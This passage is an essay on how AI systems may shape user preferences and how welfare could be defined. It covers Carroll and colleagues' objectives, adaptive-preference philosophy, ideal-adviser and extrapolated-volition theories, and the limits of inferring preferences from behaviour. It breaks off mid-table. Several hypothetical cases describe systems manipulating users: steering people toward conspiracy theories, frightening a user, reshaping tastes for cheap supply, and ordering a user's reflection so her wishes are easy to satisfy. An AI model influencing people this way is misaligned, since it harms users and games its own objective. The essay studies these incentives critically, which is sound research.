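For Bob, only inaction passes. Over H steps, natural Bob gives inaction a total of 10H. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at k of those steps, he gives it 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k. This is less than 10H whenever k is greater than zero, so natural Bob rules out even a single conspiracy theory. For the same reason, tired Diana rules out even a single nudge to exercise. In general, any reachable self who would rather the system did nothing can veto its actions.

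The restriction can tighten as a system becomes more powerful, because a self counts as reachable if any policy could produce it, even one the system will never follow. A medical assistant might be persuasive enough to make a patient dread all treatment. The patient would then prefer inaction, so the restriction forbids the assistant from recommending treatment even to a patient who wants it, though it would allow a less persuasive assistant to do so.

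ParetoUD is not always cautious enough, either. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system can get him to drink two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. This passes the test, and Carroll and colleagues mark it as hard to assess. When calm, Charlie scores drinking two units at 0 and drinking one at −1. But once he is anxious and drinking two, he scores it at −5, partly because of his worry. All his selves may agree that he should drink more, but he ends up feeling worse than when he started.

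The principle behind ParetoUD is also close to the one that Bykvist rejects. If life A in his example is what happens under inaction, both of the woman's selves prefer inaction, so under ParetoUD the system may not bring about life B. Yet she would be indifferent to life A while leading it, and would favour life B while leading that. Carroll and colleagues would respect the unanimous preference, whereas Bykvist would go by her attitude to each life while leading it. A designer who wants to protect her choices has reason to side with Carroll and colleagues, but one who aims at her welfare cannot assume that the selves' agreement is enough to show which life is better for her.

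### Is there a better objective?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their examples are simple and invented, but a single counterexample is enough to show that an objective does not work everywhere. Such examples cannot show how often an objective would fail with real people, and the failure of eight candidates does not prove that a ninth would fail. Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist.

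The conclusion also rests on their verdicts about what the system should do, which they invite readers to dispute. Someone who thinks Derek should become a poet can drop that objection to initial reward, but the objection based on Bob's lock-in would remain. How much excess caution matters also depends on the system. A system that optimises constrained real-time reward takes no action in any of the five examples they tabulate. This is a small loss for a system that recommends novels, but it would make a tutor or a therapy chatbot pointless, since people use these to change.

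Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic. Even without a theory of which preferences should count, people often give acceptable help to friends whose preferences are changing. A designer might therefore settle for acceptable behaviour instead of the best policy by a single standard. But people decide which changes to encourage in their friends by using a great deal of knowledge that the model leaves out.

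If the right answer differs for Bob and Diana, a ninth objective of the same kind would also fail, because their cases are identical in the model. A better objective would need to use more information, such as how each of them came to have their preferences.

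## When does the way a preference was formed count against it?

Bob came to want conspiracy theories because a system kept showing them to him, and Diana came to want exercise because a trainer kept nudging her. Philosophers have long asked whether the way a preference was formed can discredit it. They have mostly discussed adaptive preferences, which people form in response to limited options or deprivation, as when someone wants little because little is available.

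The standard example comes from Aesop. A fox sees grapes hanging from a vine, finds that he cannot reach them, calls them sour and stops wanting them. Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable to criticise preference utilitarianism. Suppose that the fox wants grapes if and only if he can have them. He will then be satisfied whether or not he is given the grapes, so the theory provides no reason to choose either outcome. Yet he would be better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them. A 1982 version of Elster's chapter, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, adds that the fox's preferences can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks them sour only because he is convinced that he will not get any.

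In the fable, the fox is also mistaken, because the grapes are not sour. Someone who counts only informed preferences could correct the mistake and disregard his new opinion. But as Richard Holton points out in his preface to a later edition of Elster's book, the fox might instead have lost his desire for the grapes, or come to want not to eat them. He would then have everything he wanted and no false belief to correct.

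### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster does not object to every change of this kind. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train himself to want only what he can have. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it is compatible with autonomy, which is roughly a person's control over their own ends. In the fox's case, a drive working "behind his back" adjusts his desires to what is available without any planning on his part, and Elster argues that this undermines his autonomy.

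The charge needs an account of autonomy, and Elster admits that he has none. He treats autonomy as "a mere residual", whatever remains after setting aside the desires that irrational mechanisms have shaped. Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because Elster cannot explain what is wrong with adaptation by saying that it destroys autonomy if autonomy is just what remains without adaptation and similar processes.

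Colburn finds three ways of separating the fox from the Stoic in Elster's text and rejects them all. Elster describes adaptation as purely causal, but the Stoic's training has causes too. Elster also describes it as unconscious, but people don't consciously make themselves hungry either, and nobody thinks that wanting dinner threatens their autonomy. Finally, Elster suggests that a mere drive shapes the fox's preferences, whereas the Stoic's character planning is guided by a preference about his own preferences. Colburn answers with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A wife who was brought up to be obedient does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of disobedient wants. If her wish to be obedient suppresses her reluctance, a higher-order preference has prevailed, yet she hardly seems more autonomous. That wish might itself be a case of sour grapes, if her society has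 no place for independent women.

In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), Luc Bovens looks at the result of a preference change instead of the process. He argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and that sour grapes does not. The fox turns against one bunch of grapes without rethinking what makes grapes worth eating, while the Stoic can revise his reasons as well. But a fox who deceived himself more thoroughly, by deciding that all grapes of that colour were sour, would be consistent again and pass this test.

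### Covert influence

Colburn takes autonomy to be deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must endorse the value, or be disposed to endorse it if she reflected. Her reflection must also be independent, meaning free of influences that would make the decision less her own. Colburn argues that covert influences destroy independence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as it stays hidden from her.

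He borrows an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. In the interval the audience wants ice cream, and they all suppose they want it because it is nice. If the cinema told them about the frames, some might see the desire as an unwelcome craving, and others might find good reasons of their own for wanting ice cream. Either way, the frames would no longer be the whole explanation of a sincere preference. Hunger is different, because you can know why you are hungry and still be hungry for that reason. The fox is like the cinema audience, because he could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them.

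This works well for the fox who deceives himself about the grapes, but less well for Holton's fox, who simply loses his desire for them. That fox might recognise that he stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach, and still not want them. The influence on him would then not be covert, so Colburn would have no objection to his preference. Donald Bruckner's more basic objection, in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), is that Colburn's argument fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences that covert influences produce.

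A preference with a bad history can still be worth satisfying. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Hugh Breakey imagines a woman, Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now free of them and loves the game, so forbidding her to play would harm her. Colburn could agree, since he is writing about autonomy, not welfare. But a designer who wants to make people's lives go better then couldn't simply discard every preference that fails Colburn's test.

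### Contentment among the deprived

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum came to adaptive preferences through a different problem, that of people who have lived with poverty or subordination for so long that they no longer complain. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes Sen as writing that someone hungry, homeless and ill can still score high on happiness or desire-fulfilment if he has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". A satisfaction survey might rank him above a healthy man with larger ambitions, and a government that relied on it would help the wrong man. Sen therefore rejects such measures of welfare. He and Nussbaum look instead at capabilities, the things a person has a real opportunity to do or be, such as being well nourished.

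On Nussbaum's account, people have adaptive preferences if they do not want something on her list of central capabilities because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledges that the list goes against what many women seem to want. She answers the charge of paternalism by saying that governments should secure the opportunity and leave people free to decline it. She thinks this only partly answers the charge, because the kind of choice she values involves critical reasoning that plays little part in many people's lives.

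Serene Khader thinks some cases of this sort differ from the fox's. A girl who has always eaten last and least may never have wanted more, so she may have no earlier desire to give up. In the definition LibreTexts reproduces, Khader calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that did not favour that flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it in conditions that did. If the girl is undernourished, her preference for small meals probably meets all three conditions. A fox with plenty of other food does not have an adaptive preference in this sense, because he can flourish without grapes.

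The four criteria differ in what they find wrong with a preference and in what they take for granted:

| Criterion | When a preference is suspect | What it faults | Does it assume a theory of welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | An unconscious drive fitted it to the available options | History | No |
| Colburn | The influence behind it works only while hidden from the person | History | No, but it assumes a theory of autonomy |
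| Khader | It conflicts with basic flourishing, and bad conditions explain it | Content and history | Yes, though only a vague one about basic flourishing |
| Nussbaum | It rejects a listed capability, and injustice, oppression, ignorance or habit deformed it | Content and history | Yes, in the form of a list |

A preference theorist could adopt Elster's or Colburn's criterion and keep her theory of welfare by counting only the preferences that pass. But neither criterion depends on what the preference is for, so if the girl knew exactly why she had come to prefer small meals and went on preferring them, her preference would pass both. Khader and Nussbaum can object to it because they begin with some idea of what is good for the girl.

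Khader has another reason for defining adaptive preferences by flourishing. Critics who say that a deprived woman's preferences are not autonomous can easily go on to discount whatever she says about her own life. If they claim only that a particular preference is bad for her, they can still treat her as a competent judge and take her reasons seriously.

A definition based on flourishing can also be misused, and Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders are liable to make. They may treat a lack of options as a fault in someone's psychology, misread a trade-off between goods, or fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of flourishing. A mother who eats little may have little food, or she may be saving for school fees. Khader therefore wants anyone who suspects an adaptive preference to investigate it together with the people concerned.

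It is unclear how common such preferences are. LibreTexts describes research by Tania Burchardt on the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. This is evidence that hardship shapes choices, but it doesn't show that those who left chose badly. David Clark, writing about development studies, found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt to their circumstances.

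### In defence of adapting

Breakey thinks the critics have confused several different psychological changes. One of Nussbaum's examples is Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought that abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Breakey replies that Vasanti never came to prefer the abuse. She hated it but had learned to think that her wishes did not matter. He calls this resignation, and a preference theorist can deal with it by counting the wishes she no longer acts on. This is a good reply about Vasanti, but it is less help to anyone who has only a record of her choices, which might look the same if she had stopped minding the abuse.

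Breakey also distinguishes the person who still wants something but believes that acting on the desire would be wrong from the person who works up a disgust for something unavailable, then loses that disgust once the thing becomes available. On his reading, the fox reasons badly because he moves from "I can't have these grapes" to "nobody would want them". The Stoics and Epicureans instead advised people to stop wanting what they were unlikely to get. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation and argues that it is usually good for the people who do it.

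The main benefit of adaptation is happiness. People who give up a hopeless desire avoid disappointment and anxiety, and they can put their time and effort into other desires. Breakey argues that adaptation can also bring people closer to what is objectively good for them, because real human goods have to suit human capacities. Nussbaum herself thinks that we are better off for having given up the childhood wish to fly. Adaptation can increase a person's freedom too, since, as the Stoic Epictetus warned, anyone who can grant or withhold what you want is your master.

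For Breakey, it is enough for autonomy that the person is aware at some level that pursuing the desire is not working. They do not need the deliberate training that the Stoics practised. Someone who burns a former lover's photographs is consciously shaping what they want, even without a programme for improving their character, and Breakey sees no reason to deny them autonomy.

He does limit what such a preference can justify. A woman in an illiberal society may reasonably stop wanting a career, and others should respect this preference when they decide how to treat her. But it gives them no reason to deny careers to her daughters, whose circumstances may be different. *Disability, rationality, and justice* similarly distinguishes preferences that are unreliable guides to well-being from those that are unreliable guides to what justice requires. It treats both as non-autonomous but only the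 first as irrational. A person can therefore be right that her life is going well and still have a claim to more than she asks for.

Bruckner's own defence of adaptive preferences depends much less on their history. In the version Breakey quotes, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. Amy's love of tennis easily passes this test. It is hard, though, to say what the examination involves. Bruckner accepts that some kinds of reflection are not enough, and that requiring full information about the alternatives would demand too much. Friedman's obedient wife might well endorse her obedience, because her upbringing also shaped the standards by which she would judge it.

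Disabled people who say they are content with their lives sometimes hear that they have merely adapted. Elizabeth Barnes discusses this in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), and in later work she argues that the usual criteria do not justify dismissing what disabled people say. Elster's standard is so demanding that few of anyone's preferences meet it. Bovens requires consistency, and many disabled people's preferences are consistent. On Sen's and Nussbaum's approach, a preference is adaptive if limited options have moved someone towards something worse, so a critic who uses it must already have reason to think that being disabled is worse. Disabled people who say they are content dispute this. Barnes's argument still leaves room to question some people's contentment, since a doctor can find that the girl who eats last is undernourished without first deciding whether to trust what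 she says about her life.

*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that it is a mistake to focus on adaptive preferences, which philosophers often treat as a reason to revise their theories of morality, justice or the personal good. A pair of cases makes this claim plausible. Suppose a rich girl with every opportunity takes up a starvation diet because it is fashionable. She has not adapted to scarcity, but satisfying her preference is just as bad for her as it is for the girl who always ate last. Starvation causes the harm in both cases, and a theory of welfare that fails to count that harm in one case will fail to count it in the other.

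How a preference was formed can still matter, because acquiring it may have been bad for someone even if satisfying it is now good for them. At thirty, Amy may be better off playing tennis than doing anything else open to her, because she has come to love it. But when she was six, a childhood that led her to love something else might have been better for her. Hedonists, preference theorists and objective-list theorists can all accept both claims. Whether to satisfy a preference someone already has is therefore a separate question from whether to give it to them.

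### A system that shapes tastes openly

Suppose Mira plays the cello in an amateur quartet every Thursday. Her entertainment service tells her that it will try to make her prefer short videos, which it can supply cheaply. It explains that it will offer her videos each evening and adjust them until she looks forward to them. She shrugs and keeps her subscription. A year later she has left the quartet and prefers the videos. She reads a full record of what the service did and says she is glad it did it.

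Strictly speaking, this is not a case of sour grapes, because Mira could have stayed in the quartet. Nor did the change happen without her knowledge. Elster could still object that the change did not originate in her, which also troubles him about adaptation. The service chose her new tastes, and she let it. If she had asked it to rid her of her taste for the cello, she would have been planning her own character with its help.

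Colburn's verdict depends on how the videos work. If they hold Mira's attention through a trick that would fail once she noticed it, the influence is covert despite the announcement. If her taste survives a full understanding of its origin, as the case supposes, the influence is not covert and he has no objection on that ground. Her preference might still fail to be independent, because he leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough for independence. He allows that a person who decides to have someone else change her preferences by covert techniques might count as planning her character, but in his example the decision to change is her own.

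Mira also passes Bruckner's test, because she has examined her preference and endorses it. One might reply that the service produced the endorsement along with the preference. But then one needs a way to tell good endorsements from bad ones, and the service may have influenced whichever of her attitudes one uses to do that.

Khader's definition applies only if Mira's preference conflicts with basic flourishing and she formed it under bad conditions. If she sleeps well and sees other friends, her preference is compatible with basic flourishing, so the definition does not apply. If she now sees nobody and is miserable on the evenings when the service is down, her preference may conflict with basic flourishing, but she formed it in a comfortable flat with every opportunity. Khader could count living with such a service as a bad condition. Otherwise the definition will miss the harm, because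 Khader had deprivation in mind.

Nussbaum would also have trouble objecting, even if her list covers friendship and play. Mira still has the opportunity for both, because the quartet would take her back. Neither oppression nor ignorance explains her preference. Habit may have produced it, but she has since reflected on it. Nussbaum would have a clearer objection if so many players had left for the videos that no quartet remained to join.

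Breakey's defence of adaptation does not support the service, because it covers desires that a person is unlikely to satisfy, and Mira was satisfying hers every Thursday. The service can also be at fault even if her present preference is not. Mira may now be better off with the videos than being dragged back to rehearsals, though a year ago it may have been better for her to keep playing. But showing this requires comparing the two lives, and her earlier and later preferences rank them differently, as with the artist who becomes a banker. An objective-list theorist can settle the comparison by saying what music and company are worth, but that is a judgement about what is good for Mira, not about how her preference was formed.

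Openness would not distinguish Bob from Diana either. If both systems had explained what they were doing, and both people had later approved, the two histories would match on everything Colburn's and Bruckner's tests cover. Bob's approval would still rest on false beliefs, but discounting it for that reason means asking what he would want if he knew better.

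## Can welfare be defined as what a person would want under better conditions?

Some philosophers define a person's welfare by idealised preferences, such as those the person would have if they knew more. Loeb (1995) called these full-information theories "enormously popular". If one of them works, a designer could define welfare without deciding what is good for people.

### From better information to good advice

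In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at times when those facts can make a difference. Nobody may praise, threaten or reward the person meanwhile. A desire that would survive this process is rational, and a person's good depends on the desires they would have afterwards.

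In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask which job he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose the professor wants to stay only because his parents taught him to despise any less famous university. If he pictured often and vividly enough how much more he would enjoy the work in Los Angeles, he might no longer want to stay at Harvard. By Brandt's test, the new job would then be better for him, even though he now prefers to stay.

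Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how the conditions accumulate. The person may need to know about the alternatives as well as the option itself, and they must be able to understand what they are told and reason well from ends to means. Even to choose between two films, they would need to know how each would affect them, which they can learn only by watching both. Each condition deals with a counterexample but makes the informed person less like the actual one. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's wish to spend the evening on a hard problem has little to do with what would be a good evening for the labourer.

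Information can also remove a desire that the actual person needs. Luke Muehlhauser and his pseudonymous co-author crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the times. That person's fully informed self already knows the times and so has no desire to look them up.

Peter Railton's solution (1986) was to have the informed self advise the actual one. On his account, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The labourer's informed self can love theorems and still want the labourer to want an evening of cards. The informed filmgoer can want the actual one to look up the times. Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

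The adviser's motive matters, though. Shemmer points out that wanting a neighbour to sweep a shared path more often doesn't make the sweeping good for the neighbour. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and toil for his actual self, toil would count as good for the actual self under Railton's definition. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting to promote their welfare. Shemmer tries requiring only that the advice be reasonable and that the adviser be able to justify it, but concludes that the resulting definition no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by welfare.

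The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes his comparison with a watch. People change the battery because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. If the watch determined what time it was, no reading could be wrong and a new battery would improve nothing. Enoch suspects that philosophers who appeal to informed desires are similarly trying to track a good that exists independently of desire.

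Sobel replies with a comparison to tasting ice cream. Someone who wants to find out which flavour she likes best will clear her palate between samples and vary the order, so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used beforehand. She can do this without believing that one flavour is best independently of her tastes. Information similarly lets a person's preference respond to what an option would really be like.

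This is a good reason to correct false beliefs, and it doesn't require a judgement about what is worth wanting. But it doesn't support every improvement philosophers propose. Making people calmer or more patient changes how they react to an option they already understand, and anyone who adds such a condition must think the calm reaction is the better guide.

### Can one person compare every life?

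A taster can deal with the effect of order by starting again on another day, but nobody can unlearn everything they know and learn it again in a different order. Velleman objects to Brandt that people respond to facts only as presented, and that different presentations of the same facts can produce different desires. A smoker might read the death rate from lung cancer or watch a film of one patient's last month. Both may be accurate, but the film is more likely to make him want to stop. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help much, since a film of friends smoking happily after dinner would be vivid too.

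The order in which a person learns and experiences things creates a similar problem. Someone who reads a persuasive defence of solitary scholarship before falling in love may come to want a different life from someone who does these in the opposite order, even if they end up knowing the same facts. Ten pieces of information can come in 3,628,800 orders. This wouldn't matter if every order led to the same preferences. Otherwise, one can either count only the preferences that all the orders produce, which leaves some lives unranked, or choose one order, which partly determines the result.

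In a 1994 paper, Sobel himself argued that full-information accounts face a deeper difficulty, because people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can make a person unfit to judge another. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain, he considers an adviser who lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and regains all the memories at the end. But a sceptic's memory of a devout life is quite unlike living it. The process might also drive the adviser insane. And an adviser who had known a perfect existence might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as someone might despair of life after an accident had damaged their mind.

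Rosati doubts that such an adviser is conceivable. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Choosing a life partly determines what you will be able to appreciate, whereas eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give you new tastes. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

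Norlin answers that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. The standard could instead be what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. This is more practical, but it can leave in place the preferences that most need correcting. The girl who has always eaten last may be unable to imagine an equal place at the table, so on Norlin's standard her preference for small meals might go uncorrected.

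Rosati's other objection is that an ideal adviser may have no authority over the person advised. In Norlin's summary, if someone hates chocolate, the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-loving self give her no reason to order chocolate pie. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be, so advice that appeals to such an ideal can matter even to someone whose other desires conflict with it. This reply helps if a woman wishes she were more sympathetic, but not if she is content to be obtuse.

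In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of a person, each developed from a different starting time or along a different path, and these versions would vote and trade. No member would have to live every life or undergo amnesia. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that no member could compare all the lives either, and that if most possible lives would drive the person insane, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be insane. A reader commenting on the post asks why voting should settle comparisons within one person when few people think it settles comparisons between people. The parliament yields an answer, but whoever allots the seats decides how much each version counts.

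### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied the same idea to AI, proposing that a superintelligent system should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates the idea with a friend who asks for orange juice. You find only lemonade and bring it because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know. A superintelligence would do the same on a larger scale, working out what people would want if they had its knowledge, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better.

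"Coherent" means that the system should act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. It should protect people from being killed by a hostile machine if nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes include that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone if people would still disagree about them.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 stress that Yudkowsky proposed a way for an AI system to find out what is valuable, not a definition of value. A method can be useful without giving the right answer in every conceivable case, which weakens some objections to ideal advisers. But a designer still has to know what the method should approximate. If two ways of informing a person lead to opposite wishes, better computing won't show the designer which one to use.

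Arbital's discussion of circular preferences shows how much the designer has to decide. Someone's preferences among three pizza toppings might run in a circle, like the stamp collector's. The designer could have them choose from all three at once, give them whichever they would enjoy most, let them order for themselves, or work out what they would ask for after learning about the circle. These methods could lead to different pizzas. Going by enjoyment is close to hedonism, while letting people order puts their choice first. Arbital acknowledges that even terms such as "know more" seem value-laden.

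A self that knew everything would know how intensely a heroin addict wants the drug. In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a writer, evidently Yudkowsky, says that this knowledge should not count as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather use his present values to judge the experiences he might have. Most people will agree about heroin, but under the same rule a couple would judge parenthood by the values they hold before they have children, which is harder to accept.

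Combining different people's wishes requires further choices. Arbital describes a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in Bostrom's original parliament, where each member has a chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose that 99 per cent of members would use the world's resources to give everyone else a benefit worth 1, and that 1 per cent would use them to do harm worth −100. If talks fail, the majority can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do better to give the minority all the resources in return for a promise not to harm them.

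### When the system conducts the reflection

An AI system that serves people's idealised preferences might also help to produce them. Suppose a system has to satisfy the preferences Ana would have after reflection, and it also decides how she reflects. It can give her the same true facts in either of two orders. If she hears about distant countries first, she will want a life of travel and study, and the system can satisfy 60 per cent of her wishes. If she hears about the comforts of home first, she will want a quiet life with a daily puzzle, and the system can satisfy 95 per cent. A system that maximises this percentage will start with the comforts of home, and it can do so without lying to her or leaving anything out.

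If the real Ana reflects in this way, the system changes her preferences and may have an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense. If the system only simulates her, the real Ana stays the same, so their definition doesn't apply. But in both cases, the system has helped choose the standard it is judged by. Arbital notes a related problem with asking what civilisation would think in a thousand years, since the AI would affect the answer.

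Designers could fix the procedure in advance and reward the system only for predicting its result accurately. A separate process would then act on the prediction. This would remove the incentive to steer Ana towards wishes that are easy to satisfy, provided nothing rewards the predictor for how well those wishes are satisfied. But the designers must still choose the order, medium and length of her reflection, which makes this a form of privileged reward.

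Trying many procedures and keeping the one with the most appealing result is also risky. Arbital warns against trying a dozen definitions of extrapolated volition, because the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. This is Goodhart's law applied to the definition, since the designers would be using what looks right to them as a proxy for what is right.

### Looking for the preferences behind people's choices

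Even if philosophers agreed on the right conditions, someone would still have to find out what actual people would want under them. Behavioural economists have worked on this problem because their experiments show that people make systematic mistakes. Fanciullo describes one approach, looking for latent preferences, which are the ones people would act on if they were perfectly rational.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) try to assess welfare without any theory of what people really want. They call x unambiguously better than y for a person if that person never chooses y when x is also available, whatever the circumstances. Circumstances include anything that affects the choice without changing the options, such as the order of dishes on a counter. Suppose a customer takes fruit when fruit comes first and cake when cake comes first, but never takes a stale sandwich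 when either is available. Fruit and cake are both better for her than the sandwich, but the criterion does not rank fruit against cake.

Some choices are plainly mistakes. An American visitor to London may look left, see no traffic and step in front of a bus coming from the right. Bernheim and Rangel would discard this choice because there is independent evidence that the visitor misunderstood the options. This requires only the modest judgement that people's choices deserve less weight when they are wrong about what they are choosing. But this criterion doesn't cover many of the cases that matter for AI. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning usually knows how late it is. If he resolves each morning to stop at midnight, his choices conflict, and the criterion doesn't determine which to follow.

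The criterion also becomes less informative when a system controls the circumstances in which people choose. If a recommender finds even one way of presenting the stale sandwich that gets the customer to take it instead of fruit, fruit no longer counts as unambiguously better for her. A persuasive enough system could leave almost everything unranked unless someone discarded the choices it had influenced, and they would have to decide which kinds of influence make a choice unreliable.

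In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the search for latent preferences itself. They argue that behavioural economists treat a human being as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assume that the agent's consistent preferences should appear once the faults are corrected. But nothing in psychology shows that such an agent exists. A customer choosing between cake and fruit could have unlimited attention, perfect self-control and flawless logic, and might still feel like having whichever came first. Logic doesn't require her to prefer one to the other, and being drawn to whatever is in front of her need not be an error.

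The objection doesn't affect the visitor in London, who clearly wants to stay alive, but it does show that a person may have no definite preference even after their mistakes are removed. An economist who then picks fruit for the customer because it is healthier has made a judgement about welfare, and calling that choice the customer's latent preference hides the judgement.

### One behaviour, opposite wants

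Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their preferences, even if everyone has definite preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores the available actions, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy π, where π = p(R), and has to work back to R.

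Suppose that Lena can spend each evening walking or watching television, and she always walks. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for walking | Reward for television | How Lena plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| She is anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| She has no preference | 0 | 0 | Walks whatever the rewards are |

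A helpful system should make it easier for Lena to walk if she is rational, but keep her at home if she is anti-rational. Any person's behaviour can be interpreted in these two opposite ways. The opposite planner −p treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, which means that the opposite planner with the opposite rewards produces exactly the same behaviour.

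More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking Lena doesn't help either if speaking is one of the actions she plans, because an anti-rational Lena who hated walking would say she loved it.

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A programmer can turn the rational Lena into the anti-rational one just by replacing "highest" with "lowest" and reversing the signs of the rewards, so the two programs are almost equally long.

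A realistic explanation of Lena does even worse. It has to describe her biases and distinguish her mistakes from her real preferences, and her behaviour alone doesn't contain this information. The explanation on which she has no preferences needs only a list of what she does and an instruction to do it. Since every explanation must reproduce that list, none can be much shorter. Occam's razor therefore tends to favour explanations that nobody would believe. The result doesn't hold for every programming language, since one could invent a language that gives the realistic explanation a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the idea of a reasonable language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as one.

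Guessing wrong can lead to a large loss. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and a system chooses Lena's evening for her, picking the walk with probability q and television otherwise. If walking is worth 1 to her and television −1, she loses 2(1 − q) on average compared with the better evening. If the values are the other way round, she loses 2q on average. Whatever q is, one of these losses is at least 1, which is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem from earlier work that gives the same bound in general.

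Nobody really thinks that Lena is anti-rational, including Armstrong and Mindermann. They argue that people rule this out by relying on "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which observation alone can't supply. They think humans must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. But people who agree that Lena likes walking may disagree about less extreme cases, such as the man who scrolls until two. He may value scrolling above sleep and plan well, or value sleep more and plan badly.

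### Assumptions that developers build in

Developers usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard formula, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If walking has a utility of 1 for Lena, television has 0 and β is 2, she walks on about 88 per cent of evenings. She would walk just as often if walking had a utility of −1 and β were −2. Developers rule out the second case by requiring β to be positive.

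This assumption gives the right answer for Lena, but it treats lasting weaknesses as preferences. If the man scrolls past midnight on 88 per cent of nights, a system using the formula will conclude that he is better off doing so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend richer models, in which people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Such models can explain some mistakes without treating them as preferences. But Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that one could explain biases in general as efficient adaptations to the conditions in which humans evolved. They say that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would wrongly assume that people's goals roughly match evolution's.

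In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a social media user as having an impulsive System 1 and a deliberate System 2. They assume that the user's welfare is what System 2 values. System 1 can keep the user scrolling after System 2 would have stopped.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what follows. Each video costs System 2 one unit of time. The first five videos are worth 3 units each and the rest are worth nothing, so a user ruled by System 2 would watch five and gain 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. Now suppose that from the fifth video onwards, System 1 makes the user watch another with probability p. The expected number of extra videos is p/(1 − p):

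| Pull of System 1 (p) | Videos watched on average | Value to System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
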